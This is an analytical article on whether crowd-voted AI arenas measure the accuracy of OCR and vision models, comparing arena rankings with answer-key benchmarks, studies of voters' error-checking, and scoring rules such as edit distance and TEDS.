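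More battles also bring a company more data, because its models receive the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% combined. They also trained three versions of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the arena, and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, which uses 500 difficult arena prompts and a language model as judge. The version with no arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the version with no arena data scored 66.5% and the version with 70% scored 65.9%.

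Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge is not the live arena. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a gain in rank. The result is still informative because the training more than doubled the model's win rate on arena-style questions but left its share of correct answers on MMLU practically unchanged.

### What Arena changed

Several of Arena's rules now address these complaints. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was in the arena before its release, until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the one tested. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

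That rule would have covered Maverick if somebody had noticed the difference. It offers less protection against later changes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* once required services built on other companies' models to stay unchanged while they were listed. The current rules do not require this of a company's own model, which must only remain available for 30 days after launch. Companies may still test several variants, see the results in private and release whichever one voters liked most.

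## Why errors in visual and OCR answers are hard to see

Even when an arena shows both answers at once and identifies the models correctly, voters still have to find the mistakes. People can sometimes recognise a false claim about history from memory, but few know the figures on an invoice they have just received. To check a transcription, they have to compare it with the scan.

To check one figure, the bookkeeper has to find it on the scan, compare the two versions symbol by symbol, and return to the answer without losing their place. To catch omissions, they also have to search the scan for anything missing from the answer.

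| Error | Example on an invoice | How a voter could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters | $4,718.50 for $4,178.50 | Compare every symbol with the scan |
| Shifted rows or columns | Each price sits one line too low | Match each number to its row and column headings |
| Omission | A late-payment charge is missing | Go through the scan and look for each item in the answer |
| Invented text | A delivery date where the scan has only a smudge | Go through the answer and look for each item on the scan |
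| Wrong reading order | Two columns of small print run together, line by line | Read the passage for sense and follow it on the scan |

A voter who looks up each item of the answer on the scan will find invented text but not omissions, because nothing in the answer points to a missing line. Looking up each item of the scan in the answer will reveal omissions but not invented text. A full check therefore takes two passes per answer, or four for a battle between two answers. Values placed in the wrong row are especially easy to miss, because every number in the answer is on the page. A voter who only confirms that $310 appears somewhere on the invoice will approve a table that lists it beside the wrong item.

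*Transcribing historical Canadian weather data* describes how specialists compare each table that volunteers or staff have typed with an image of the original, checking early on for missing and repeated rows. Typical errors that software can't easily correct include typing 57 instead of 51, or 1.01 instead of 10.1.

A program can rarely make one kind of error and often make another. *OmniDocBench*, by Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, scored text, formulas, tables and reading order separately on 981 PDF pages. Marker reproduced English text more closely than Mathpix but scored lower on tables, 67.6 out of 100 against 77.0. A vote between the two would not record whether the voter had looked at the text or the tables. The test's answer key also took a lot of work, because annotators had to verify every character of a software-made draft and three researchers then corrected the formulas and tables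 that still wouldn't display.

### Visible garbage and fluent mistakes

Older OCR programs recognise characters with little or no knowledge of which words make sense. When they fail, they often produce strings like "tonmunti", which a reader notices without looking at the page. A VLM generates text piece by piece, basing each piece partly on the image and partly on what usually comes next, so its mistakes are more often real words in sensible sentences.

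"Tonmunti" comes from a medieval court roll. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, trained a small, older-style model to read such rolls, then had Gemini 3 Pro correct the Latin in its transcription without seeing the page. In the first four lines of one case, the small model made ten errors. Nine were misspellings or nonsense words, and only one was a wrong word that fitted the sentence. Gemini's version had four errors, but three were misleading. For example, it dropped one word and changed another that the small model had read correctly.

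Someone comparing the two versions without the manuscript might count nine errors in the uncorrected text and one in Gemini's, when the true counts were ten and four. Gemini's text was more accurate but harder to use safely, since a historian who sees a nonsense word at least knows where to look again. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the corrected text without the uncorrected one beside it.

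This experiment exaggerates the problem, because Gemini never saw the page. But VLMs that see the page also add things that aren't there. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 OCR programs and VLMs on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Its main measure was the character error rate, the number of single-character corrections a transcription needs divided by the length of the true text. The median rate was 1.7% for the best VLM and 5.7% for the best older program.

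The VLMs' remaining errors were often more serious. In a patch with no readable text, most of them wrote plausible words, although they were told to mark such places as illegible. Different models wrote different words, so the words can't have come from the page. Some VLMs added people to lists of names, or replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the page was clearly legible. A wrong name changes only a few characters, so it barely affects the error rate. But these archives are used in human rights investigations, where a wrong name can do far more harm than a page of misspellings.

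Gardella and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own computers. This excludes the commercial models near the top of most arenas, for which there is less evidence. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from blurred and partly covered documents. In one of their examples, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported values that were not in the image, while GPT-4o struggled with partly covered text. A visitor to OCR Arena tried a document with a sentence cut off and found that GPT-5 invented the ending, while Claude Opus left it cut off.

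VLMs can also correct text that they should copy. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on cleanly printed pages, for example by turning "standard" into "sdanartd". They then tested whether 15 programs copied the altered text exactly. olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM specialised for OCR, misread about 5% of the scrambled English words, and in 59% of those errors it restored the original word. Two older programs, Tesseract and docTR, never did this. Neither did the VLM Gemini 3 Flash, so the fault isn't inherent to VLMs.

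On an invoice, a model with this fault could turn a supplier's unusual name into a common word. It may be less likely to change digits, because a string of digits is about as hard to predict as random letters. In a separate test, one VLM never restored words that the researchers had replaced with random letters.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with two older programs on printed Greek and Arabic books. The VLMs' wrong words were more often real words than the older programs' were, so a voter who judges by how the text looks will catch more of an older program's errors than of a VLM's. Some VLM failures are still obvious to anybody. Only the VLMs got stuck repeating text, inserted stray formatting code or slipped into the wrong alphabet. Older programs aren't the safer choice in general, however, since Tesseract was less accurate than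 most of the VLMs in Greek and all of them in Arabic.

### A table of chemical substances

One of OCR Arena's sample documents at launch was a table of chemical substances and their properties. In kbyatnal's Hacker News thread announcing the site, the commenter molf compared four models' output with the original table.

Qwen3-VL-8B mixed up the table's rows, which put many values beside the wrong substance. GPT-5.1 went wrong at a column labelled C4 and mismatched the last four columns, and almost every number in the last one was wrong. olmOCR 2 left out the only value in column C4. Gemini 3 gave argon's viscosity as 1.001E-04, where the table had 1.001E-11. The number after the E is a power of ten, so changing two characters made the value ten million times too large. Gemini 3 got it right on a second try, so a voter's verdict could depend on which attempt they saw.

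These are one user's checks of one document, and nobody else in the thread confirmed them. Molf thought there might be more errors and found the checking very time-consuming. The four models are about a year old, and their successors may well do better. Still, each model made a serious mistake on a clearly printed table, and a reader could easily miss such a mistake in a neat layout.

The commenter Molf argued that preference doesn't matter until the data are right: "Nicely formatted incorrect data is still incorrect." fzysingularity replied that this is why "arenas are generally a bad idea for assessing correctness in visual tasks".

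OCR Arena's developers answered many comments in the thread, but not these two. One developer did "totally agree" with a similar point from a third commenter, daemonologist. In daemonologist's experience, large general models almost always produce better layouts and more coherent text, but are more likely than purpose-built OCR models to skip, transpose or invent passages. In reply to a question about speed, kbyatnal also promised to publish figures for accuracy, cost and speed, but didn't explain how the site would measure accuracy.

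At the time, Qwen3-VL-8B was in ninth place, above a few proprietary models. Simon Liang, the developer with the receipt-scanning app, wrote on Product Hunt that he was very surprised by how well it performed for its size. It may have ranked that high because voters tested it on simpler documents than the substance table, or because they missed mistakes like the ones molf found. We can't tell from the ranking which explanation is right.

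### The odds of finding a wrong number

Few voters will check a whole table. If a table has 200 numbers, one of them wrong, and a voter checks ten at random, the chance of checking the wrong one is 10/200, or 5%.

If five numbers are wrong, the voter misses them all only if all five are among the 190 unchecked numbers. The chance of that is

(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) × (187/197) × (186/196) ≈ 0.77

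so the voter finds at least one of the five about 23% of the time.

| Wrong numbers out of 200 | Chance that ten random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 66% |

The voter would need to check 26 numbers to have an even chance of finding at least one of five wrong ones. If only one number were wrong, the voter would need to check 100.

The last row of the table could describe a column of 20 values that has shifted down by one line. A third of voters would still miss the error, and the rest would notice it only if they compared each value with its heading. The calculation optimistically assumes that voters recognise every wrong number they check.

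It also assumes that they choose numbers at random, and someone who notices odd values could do better. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts containing a few companies' financial results. When it could look up one figure in the source, it caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as by random choice. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught all of them. The test doesn't directly measure how well people would do. A plausible-looking error would also give a human checker fewer clues.

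Voters only have to work out which answer has more errors, not find them all. If one table has 20 wrong numbers and the other has one, a voter who checks ten numbers in each will usually identify the worse table. Arenas can therefore identify very bad OCR. But if one table has a single wrong number and the other has none, 95% of voters who check ten numbers in each will miss the error and have to choose on some other basis, such as the layout.

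### Experiments on checking by eye

Even people who check every entry miss errors. Researchers who type up paper questionnaires have two common ways to catch mistakes. In visual checking, a person compares the typed data with the paper by eye. In double entry, the person types everything twice and a computer flags any differences.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to visual checking, double entry or typing the data once. Each student entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once.

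Those students checked their own typing, whereas arena voters check somebody else's work. *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment closer to the voters' task. The researchers gave 38 students 680 entries that they had typed with deliberate mistakes. Students who checked by eye left an average of 12.4 errors, compared with 1.1 for those who followed along while an assistant read the paper version aloud and 0.5 for those who used double entry. The groups were small, with 12 students checking by eye and 7 listening. The researchers don't say how many mistakes they planted, so the results don't give a detection rate.

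A larger experiment with 412 students, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), confirmed that double entry is substantially more accurate, but found less support for reading aloud with a partner. When double entry isn't possible, the researchers recommend visual checking or reading aloud alone.

Many people do check accurately when the material is easy. In *Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016), 154 students checked legible data without distractions, each using one of four methods, and many corrected every error. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with time taken (0.14), and the correlation could be due to chance. But the students who took the longest were very accurate, and the least accurate had spent very little time.

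The students in these experiments were trained in their method, and in most of the experiments their explicit task was to find and correct errors. Arena voters get no training, have two answers to check and can leave at any moment. A crowded scan is also harder to check than a questionnaire with 34 entries. Arena voters probably do worse than the students, though nobody seems to have run the same experiment with OCR battles.

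The success of double entry suggests a partial remedy. An arena already has two versions of the same page, so a program could highlight where they differ to show voters where to look. Mistakes that both models make would remain hidden, but those don't help decide which model is better.

### Obstacles in the interface

When OCR Arena opened, it had no "both are bad" button, and one visitor asked for one because in some pairs neither answer deserved to win. Molf thought that if two models both got the substance table wrong, nobody should use either. A visitor who agreed had no way to record that, and a vote for the less bad table would count as an ordinary win.

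The site also displayed formulas as raw LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics, which one visitor found easy to misread. One model might write `x^{2}` where another writes x². Both are correct, but the second looks better and is easier to compare with the page. A developer said he planned to add a plugin to display formulas properly.

Some models also got stuck in a loop and kept producing text. According to daemonologist, the page broke after about 50,000 characters and visitors could no longer vote, so the looping model's obvious failure didn't count as a loss. The developers then limited the output so that visitors could still vote for the other model. The effect on the scores depends on how common loops are. In tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, loops affected 1.1% of one VLM's Greek pages and at most 1.5% of any VLM's Arabic lines. At similar rates, they would affect a small share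 of battles.

Languages that the voter can't read are a more lasting problem. One visitor wanted a model to transcribe the handwritten German on the back of some photographs because he couldn't read German. He could compare the shapes of the letters, but he would not notice if a wrong word made nonsense of the sentence. He would have been even less likely to notice if the model had invented a fluent German sentence.

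OCR Arena's sample documents were in English, and a developer acknowledged that this would bias the data towards English. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues tested models on more than 100 writing systems and found that most worked well on fewer than ten, and even the best on fewer than thirty. A high rank based mostly on English pages is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reads Amharic or Khmer. Visitors who upload pages in these languages can improve the ranking only if they can read the script. The same limitation would apply to a separate ranking for each language, which one commenter suggested.

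### When checking is easy

Some visual answers are easy to check. If a visitor uploads a photograph of three cups and asks how many there are, the answer "four" is obviously wrong. A transcription of a short street sign is nearly as easy to check, because the voter can compare the two at a glance. Most voters who look at the image will notice errors like these, so fzysingularity's objection to arenas is much weaker for such questions.

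An answer is harder to check when it contains more items and when each item is harder to find. Forty cups on a crowded shelf are much harder to count than three. The bookkeeper's original request had only two items to check, while a full transcription of a ten-page invoice may have hundreds, yet a vote on either has the same weight.

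## Vision and document arenas compared with ground truth

A ranking built from votes could still be right even if voters miss many errors on image and document tasks, because a model that makes enough mistakes should lose often enough to drop in the ranking. Researchers have compared votes on image tasks with expert opinions, and published test scores allow a rougher comparison with answer keys.

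### Experts and image votes

Chou and colleagues collected 30,000 image battles between 17 models in 2024 and checked the votes in two ways. First, four PhD students labelled up to five English-language battles for each pair of models, which gave 516 expert labels. Arena scores fitted to these labels had a correlation of 0.88 and a rank correlation of 0.87 with the scores from visitors' votes. Each model appeared in only about 61 of the labelled battles, so chance alone could easily move its expert score by 45 points. With more labels, the agreement might well have been higher.

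The second check used 100 battles that three experts, all PhD students, had labelled. Leaving out ties, voters agreed with the experts 72% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (77%). Counting ties, the figures were 56% and 59%.

However, the students labelled each battle by which answer they preferred, and nobody scored the answers against a key, so some of the agreement may come from shared tastes. Chou and colleagues write that voters may consider accuracy, but that the benchmark measures preferences and does not "explicitly evaluate factual accuracy". They see it as a complement to tests of correctness.

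Their separate ranking for OCR questions doesn't show whether votes reward accurate reading either. Every model is within two places of its position in the overall ranking, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.99. This could be because models that are good with images in general also read text well, or because the same pleasant qualities win votes whatever the question, as the effect of length on OCR votes suggests.

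*WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller image arena with a similar check. On 100 battles, two experts agreed with the voters 72.5% of the time on average. Voters had four options (left, right, tie and both bad), so this is more impressive than the same figure with two. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement. The paper describes no fact-checking by these experts.

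In one WildVision test case, a user uploaded a sudoku and asked for its first row as text, with a 0 for every empty cell. GPT-4V gave the printed digits in the right order but moved all the zeros to the end. Gemini Pro Vision gave the same digits and then invented four more. An expert could sensibly prefer GPT-4V's answer, and another expert would probably agree, even though the row is wrong.

An experiment by Chou and colleagues gives a more direct hint that preference and correctness can diverge on images. They trained a Llama model on 100,000 arena conversations with strong VLMs and compared it with Meta's own tuned version, which had over 30 times as much training data. On a set of real users' image prompts, a language model acting as judge gave the arena-trained version 56.9 points and Meta's 47.2. But on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images with an answer key, the arena-trained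 version scored 43.0% and Meta's 50.7%. The arena-trained version also did slightly worse on a test for hallucinations, though slightly better on a test of basic perception. Training on the arena conversations gave better results on every test than training on a rival data set of the same size, but it improved the model's appeal more than its accuracy.

### Strong models, weak models and the leaders

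WildVision's May 2024 leaderboard lists scores on MMMU, an exam with an answer key, for 19 of its 22 models. The rank correlation between those scores and the arena ratings is 0.81. This is good evidence for the arena, because anonymous visitors voting on answers about their own pictures, mostly of games, films and everyday scenes, ranked the models in roughly the same order as MMMU did.

However, the agreement is very uneven. The top seven models by votes all scored at least 47.9% on MMMU. Of the other twelve, all but Claude 3 Haiku (50.2%) scored 38.2% or less. Most of the correlation comes from this gap between the two groups. Among the lower twelve alone, the correlation falls to 0.33. CogVLM had the highest rating of those twelve but the second-lowest MMMU score of all 19 models. Bunny, a small model, was 15th by votes but ninth on MMMU.

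Among the top seven models, the correlation is still 0.75, so the votes didn't fail at the top of this board. But those seven were far apart, with 191 rating points between first and seventh. MMMU is also a poor test of how well a model reads an invoice, because it requires a lot of subject knowledge. CogVLM may be good at reading images but lack that knowledge.

As with the mathematics votes, a high correlation over a wide range of models is weak evidence that the leaders are in the right order. The March 2026 Vision board ranks 102 models. If the order of the top ten were reversed and the other 92 were in the right order, the rank correlation with the true order would still be 0.998.

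The same thing happens with less extreme errors. According to Arena's figures for that board, the 102 scores have a standard deviation of about 92 points, while the top fifteen have one of about 17. Suppose that each model's accuracy, converted to the same scale, differs from its arena score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 points. (The number is invented, but style alone could plausibly account for it.) The correlation between arena score and accuracy is then

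spread of scores / √(spread of scores² + 30²)

which is 0.95 for the whole board but only about 0.5 for the top fifteen. The votes are equally good in both cases. Only the distance between the models has changed.

| Comparison on the Vision board | Gap in points | Chance that the higher-ranked model is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 9 | 58% |
| 1st and 8th | 39 | 82% |
| 1st and 50th | 130 | 99.9% |

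Under this assumption, a buyer could safely use the leaderboard to rule out the bottom half of the models, so defenders of arenas are right that votes separate strong models from weak ones. But choosing the first-ranked model over the second would be only a little better than tossing a coin.

A high correlation with arena rankings can also mislead when people use it to judge a test. Lu and colleagues built an automatic test from 500 of their users' prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, and report that its ranking correlates at 0.94 with the arena's, well above the figures for MMMU and other tests with answer keys. They present this as a strength, which it is for predicting votes. But if votes and correctness differ, a test that matches the votes more closely will repeat more of their mistakes.

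### Preferences that run in circles

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found that image votes fit a single ranking poorly. They should fit well if some models are simply better than others at reading images. The researchers checked Chatbot Arena win rates against nine rules that statisticians often assume. One of the milder rules is that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C.

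The text votes satisfied five of the nine rules, and the web search votes satisfied four. The image votes satisfied only the weakest rule, which requires one model to beat each of the others in more than half of their battles. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. Lower in the ranking, three models formed a cycle, which no set of arena scores can reproduce. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

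Gharat and colleagues think that answers about images are more open-ended, which makes preferences more subjective and less consistent. If so, the Vision board would be a weaker measure of accuracy. But a second, older set of text votes broke the same eight rules as the image votes, so the problem isn't peculiar to images. The researchers also identified violations directly from the observed win rates, which can produce violations by chance. If three models are equally good, chance decides which model leads in each of the three pairings, and two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Some circles are therefore likely on any board with several closely matched models.

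A real circle could occur even if voters reward correctness. One model might read charts best, another handwriting and the third street signs, and each could win a pairing on merit. In that case, a buyer couldn't tell from a single number which of the three to use.

### Document Arena

Arena's Document board comes closer to what the bookkeeper needs. Visitors upload their own PDFs, ask for a summary, the main insights or the answer to a question, and vote on two models' replies. They judge replies about the document, which may be only a sentence long, rather than transcriptions of it. A model could misread half the page and still win if the question was about the other half.

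According to Arena, GPT-5.4 joined the board soon after it went live in March 2026 and tied for second place with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Codesota's *Live Arena* (2026), a copy of the ranking from the same month, lists 13 models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 ninth and Gemini 3 Flash tenth. That ranking is now out of date, as Arena's changelog records at least 17 more entries between April and September, most recently GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3.

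The March Document ranking is still useful for comparison with the Vision board. On the Document board, a cheap Anthropic model ranked ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. On the Vision board, the highest Anthropic model was 26th, while two Google entries at Gemini 3 Flash's price were fourth and fifth. Part of the difference is due to model versions, since the Vision board didn't yet have all the newest Claude models. But both boards used the same site and voting procedure, so a buyer who needs a model for documents can't assume that the best model for photographs will be adequate.

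Arena mentions no check of these votes against known answers in its launch announcement, and nobody else appears to have published one. Arena could run such a check by entering a few hundred PDFs whose correct answers were already recorded and counting how often the correct reply won. Without that, the Document board has the same gap as the others, and the gap is probably wider for long documents.

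### OCR Arena and tests with an answer key

Transcription should be the easiest task to compare with ground truth, because several public tests score it. One of them, olmOCR-Bench from the Allen Institute for AI, has 7,010 pass-or-fail checks on things like formulas, tables and tiny print. Six models have both olmOCR-Bench results and a score in Codesota's copy of the OCR Arena leaderboard. The olmOCR-Bench results for the four specialised OCR models come from dots-studio, which develops the dots OCR models, and those for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 come from the IDP Leaderboard's *OlmOCR Bench* page. The two publishers calculate their overall scores differently, so the table averages the seven categories that both report.

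| Model | OCR Arena score | olmOCR-Bench, seven categories | Without headers and footers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1688 | 67.7 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1595 | 68.7 | 75.8 |
| dots.ocr | 1438 | 76.2 | 73.2 |
| Nanonets OCR2 3B | 1376 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| olmOCR 2 | 1324 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek OCR | 1302 | 72.3 | 68.4 |

The rank correlation between the arena and the test is −0.43. The two rankings differ most on Gemini 3, which is first of the six in the arena and fifth on the test, and olmOCR 2, which is fifth in the arena and first on the test. Ranking the models by their share of wins instead of their arena scores gives the same result.

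This correlation is only weak evidence against the arena, because with six models a random order would give one at least as far from zero about four times in ten. The result also depends heavily on one category, the test for headers and footers, which rewards models for leaving out things like page numbers. A model therefore loses the point for copying a page number correctly. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 scored about 26% in this category, while three of the specialised models scored 94% or more. Without it, the correlation becomes +0.37.

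So a single decision about page numbers changes the sign of the result. An answer key reflects its makers' preferences, and a buyer who wants every mark on the page may disagree with them. olmOCR 2 ranks first on the test with or without headers, but fifth of six in the arena.

That also has an innocent explanation, since the Allen Institute makes both olmOCR and the test. *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, by Artifex, which sells document software itself, lists many OCR tests on which the publisher's own product comes first, second or third. Extend, the company behind OCR Arena, publishes a test called RealDocBench and ranks first on it. This can happen without cheating, because people who build a model and a test together will have the same idea of what a good transcription looks like.

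The results from a second test, OmniDocBench, are no clearer. This set of PDF pages with a hand-checked key measures how many character edits a transcription needs. dots-studio lists results for four models that are also in OCR Arena. The arena ranks them Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dots.ocr, DeepSeek OCR. The order from fewest text errors to most is dots.ocr, Gemini 3, DeepSeek OCR, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rank correlation is zero, but that means very little with only four models. Scores also depend on how the program matches a model's text to the key, and which matching method agrees best with human judgement is still an open question, according to *RankShift* (2026).

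Several other differences could explain the gaps. Visitors to OCR Arena upload whatever they like, and nobody knows how their pages compare with those in the tests. The commenter daemonologist pointed out on Hacker News that large general models can make greater leaps of inference on handwriting and poor scans. If visitors upload many of these, Gemini 3 may deserve its lead. The prompts also differ, and the model versions might too. OCR Arena lists "Gemini 3 Preview" while the tests list "Gemini 3 Pro", and GPT-5.2 appears in the arena at two reasoning levels but on the test with none stated. The published figures are not always sound either. One model on the IDP Leaderboard has an overall score of 20.6 but zeros in all seven listed categories.

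These tests therefore don't support OCR Arena's ranking, though they don't show that it is wrong either. On present evidence, a firm that picked the arena's leader for its invoices would be relying on the votes alone.

### The same pages judged both ways

dots-studio used Gemini 3 Flash in place of human voters to compare pairs of transcriptions of OmniDocBench pages, then turned its verdicts into ratings. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1128 and dots.ocr 1027, a gap that implies Gemini 3 Pro would win about 64% of comparisons. But dots.ocr's text was closer to OmniDocBench's ground truth, needing 4.8 edits per 100 characters, compared with 6.6 for Gemini 3 Pro's. Both measures used the same pages, so a difference in test pages can't explain the disagreement.

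dots-studio reports that its ratings were consistent with OCR Arena's. If so, a judge that resembles the arena's voters preferred the transcriptions with more wrong characters, and differences between documents can't explain that preference. However, the judge may have favoured a model from its own family, or given weight to tables and formulas, which the text edit count excludes.

*AmbiHTMLBench* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) made a more thorough comparison, with people. Each model has to rebuild 1,115 pages from reports, newspapers, posters and websites as web pages with the same text and layout. One ranking is based on an answer key that experts prepared, and combines text errors, block positions and table accuracy.

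The other ranking comes from preferences. Thirty-three participants saw the original page beside two reconstructions and chose the more faithful one, making 7,920 judgements. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts these choices from the verdicts of five VLMs, and used it to decide another 8,128 comparisons. In tests on judgements not used to fit the formula, its ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with the human one.

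| Model, in order of preference | Average chance of being preferred | Text error (lower is better) | Layout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0.306 | 0.843 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.8% | 0.300 | 0.834 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5% | 0.175 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 58.1% | 0.266 | 0.809 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.3% | 0.240 | 0.831 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.5% | 0.254 | 0.839 |
| Grok 4.5 | 41.8% | 0.675 | 0.395 |
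| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.4% | 0.294 | 0.822 |
| GLM-5V Turbo | 33.1% | 0.308 | 0.810 |

The winners differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on the answer key, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the clear favourite on preference, is fifth of these nine. Sol's text error is about 0.31, which means roughly 31 edits for every 100 characters, against Gemini's 18. (These counts are high partly because they include whole passages that a model left out or added.)

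Across the nine models, preference has a rank correlation of 0.50 with the overall score from the answer key, 0.65 with layout alone, and 0.27 with text accuracy alone. This would make sense if people judge a page mainly by how it looks, which they can see at a glance, and only partly by its words, which they have to read. With only nine models, though, the difference between 0.65 and 0.27 could be due to chance. Grok 4.5 also doesn't fit the pattern, since it was far behind on both layout and text but did about as well with the judges as Claude Sonnet 5.

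These participants had better conditions than arena visitors, because they could see the original page and were asked which version was more faithful to it. Even so, when the same person saw the same pair twice, the two verdicts matched only 73% of the time. The ranking was still very stable, and leaving out any one participant didn't change the order of the models.

Niu and colleagues don't regard the preference ranking as mistaken. Looking like the original is part of the task, and people may be right to tolerate a changed line break but penalize a broken table. Someone republishing a magazine page might well choose GPT-5.6 Sol, but the bookkeeper would do better with Gemini because the accounting software doesn't use the layout.

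### Roboflow's two rankings

Roboflow, unusually, ran both an arena and a test with an answer key on the same website. In the arena, visitors' votes ranked models on tasks such as OCR, captioning and finding objects. For the test, called Vision Evals, Roboflow gave every model the same images and scored the answers against the ground truth. Roboflow explained on its site in July 2026 that the evaluations showed which model got the right answer, while the arena rankings showed which one people preferred.

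Roboflow, which owns the arena, also warned users not to confuse the two rankings. Its *Vision Evals (legacy)* (2026) says, "A model can rank highly in the Arena but still struggle with OCR". It says the same of counting objects and recommends using both rankings together, but it doesn't name any such model or say how often this happens.

Roboflow's alternative test covered 77 models but gave each only 67 tasks, marked right or wrong. A model that got 80% right would have a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, so this test couldn't have ranked the leaders either. But it could at least show how many tasks a model had failed, and which ones.

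By November 2026, Roboflow's ranking pages had switched from votes to scores against ground truth. Its *OCR Benchmark* (2026) gives no reason for the switch. The benchmark covers 52 models, and its tasks include reading the number on an animal's ear tag, the dials of an electricity meter and the fields of an appliance label. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 87.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 85.7% and GPT-6.1 Terra with 81.9%. The results come from a single preliminary run, so the order of the first two could easily change.

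## Measuring correctness directly, and improving arenas

A test with an answer key needs a rule for scoring each answer, and that rule determines how much each mistake lowers the score. Suppose a model transcribes a 200-character invoice correctly except for the total, which it gives as $4,718.50 instead of $4,178.50. Five common rules would give this transcription very different scores.

| Scoring rule | What the rule looks at | Mark |
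|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The total alone | 0% |
| Field by field | Supplier, date, invoice number and total | 75% |
| Pass/fail tests | Ten checks on the page, one of them on the total | 90% |
| Table similarity (TEDS) | A table of three rows and three columns that includes the total | 98% |
| Character edit distance | All 200 characters | 99% |

Exact match gives full marks to an answer identical to the key and none to any other. Field-by-field scoring applies the same test to each field separately, so this model gets three out of four.

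Character edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the true text. The score is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the text. The swapped digits need two changes in 200 characters, so that transcription scores 99%. A transcription with the correct total that omitted "Thank you for your business" would need 27 changes and score 86.5%. A firm that chose by these scores would pick the transcription that makes it overpay by $540. On a page of 3,000 characters, a transcription with the wrong total would still score 99.9%.

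Tables need a rule that also checks where each value is. The usual one is TEDS, short for tree-edit-distance-based similarity, which Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, describe. A program represents the model's table and the correct one as trees, in which the table branches into rows and the rows into cells. It then finds the cheapest way to turn one tree into the other:

TEDS = 1 − (cost of the changes) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

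A table of three rows and three columns has 13 nodes: the table, three rows and nine cells. A structural change to a node counts as 1, while a change to a cell's text counts as the share of its characters that differ. The wrong total differs in two of nine characters, so it counts as 0.22 and the table scores 1 − 0.22/13, or 98%.

olmOCR-Bench uses pass/fail tests. One might check that a phrase is on the page, and another that the cell to the right of "Total" contains $4,178.50. The page's mark is the share of tests that the transcription passes. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, defend this method with the example of a picture caption that could correctly go before or after a passage of text. Edit distance heavily penalises one of the two positions. It can also give partial credit to a transcription that puts the caption in the middle of the passage, which is the real mistake.

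Pass/fail tests usually count equally, so a cosmetic slip can lower a score as much as a wrong amount. For *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first decided how serious each kind of error is, then built scoring rules to match. An error that could mislead a reader, such as a changed amount, must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. Writing the same table in a different code must not lower it at all. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a whole table of percentages. An older measure gave its output 98.6, the same as an output without the invented table. The new rules gave the output with the invented table 58.7 and the one without it 100.

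The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose product comes first on the new test with 90.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 85.7. A company that sets the penalties may favour its own product without meaning to. LlamaIndex also reports the detected errors separately, so users can apply their own penalties.

Roboflow's OCR benchmark combines several of these rules. As of November 2026, it requires an exact match for single values and scores transcriptions by character similarity. For structured answers, it counts matching fields and lowers the score for missing or extra ones. If a model also has to locate the text, the text must match exactly and the model's box must overlap the correct one by more than half.

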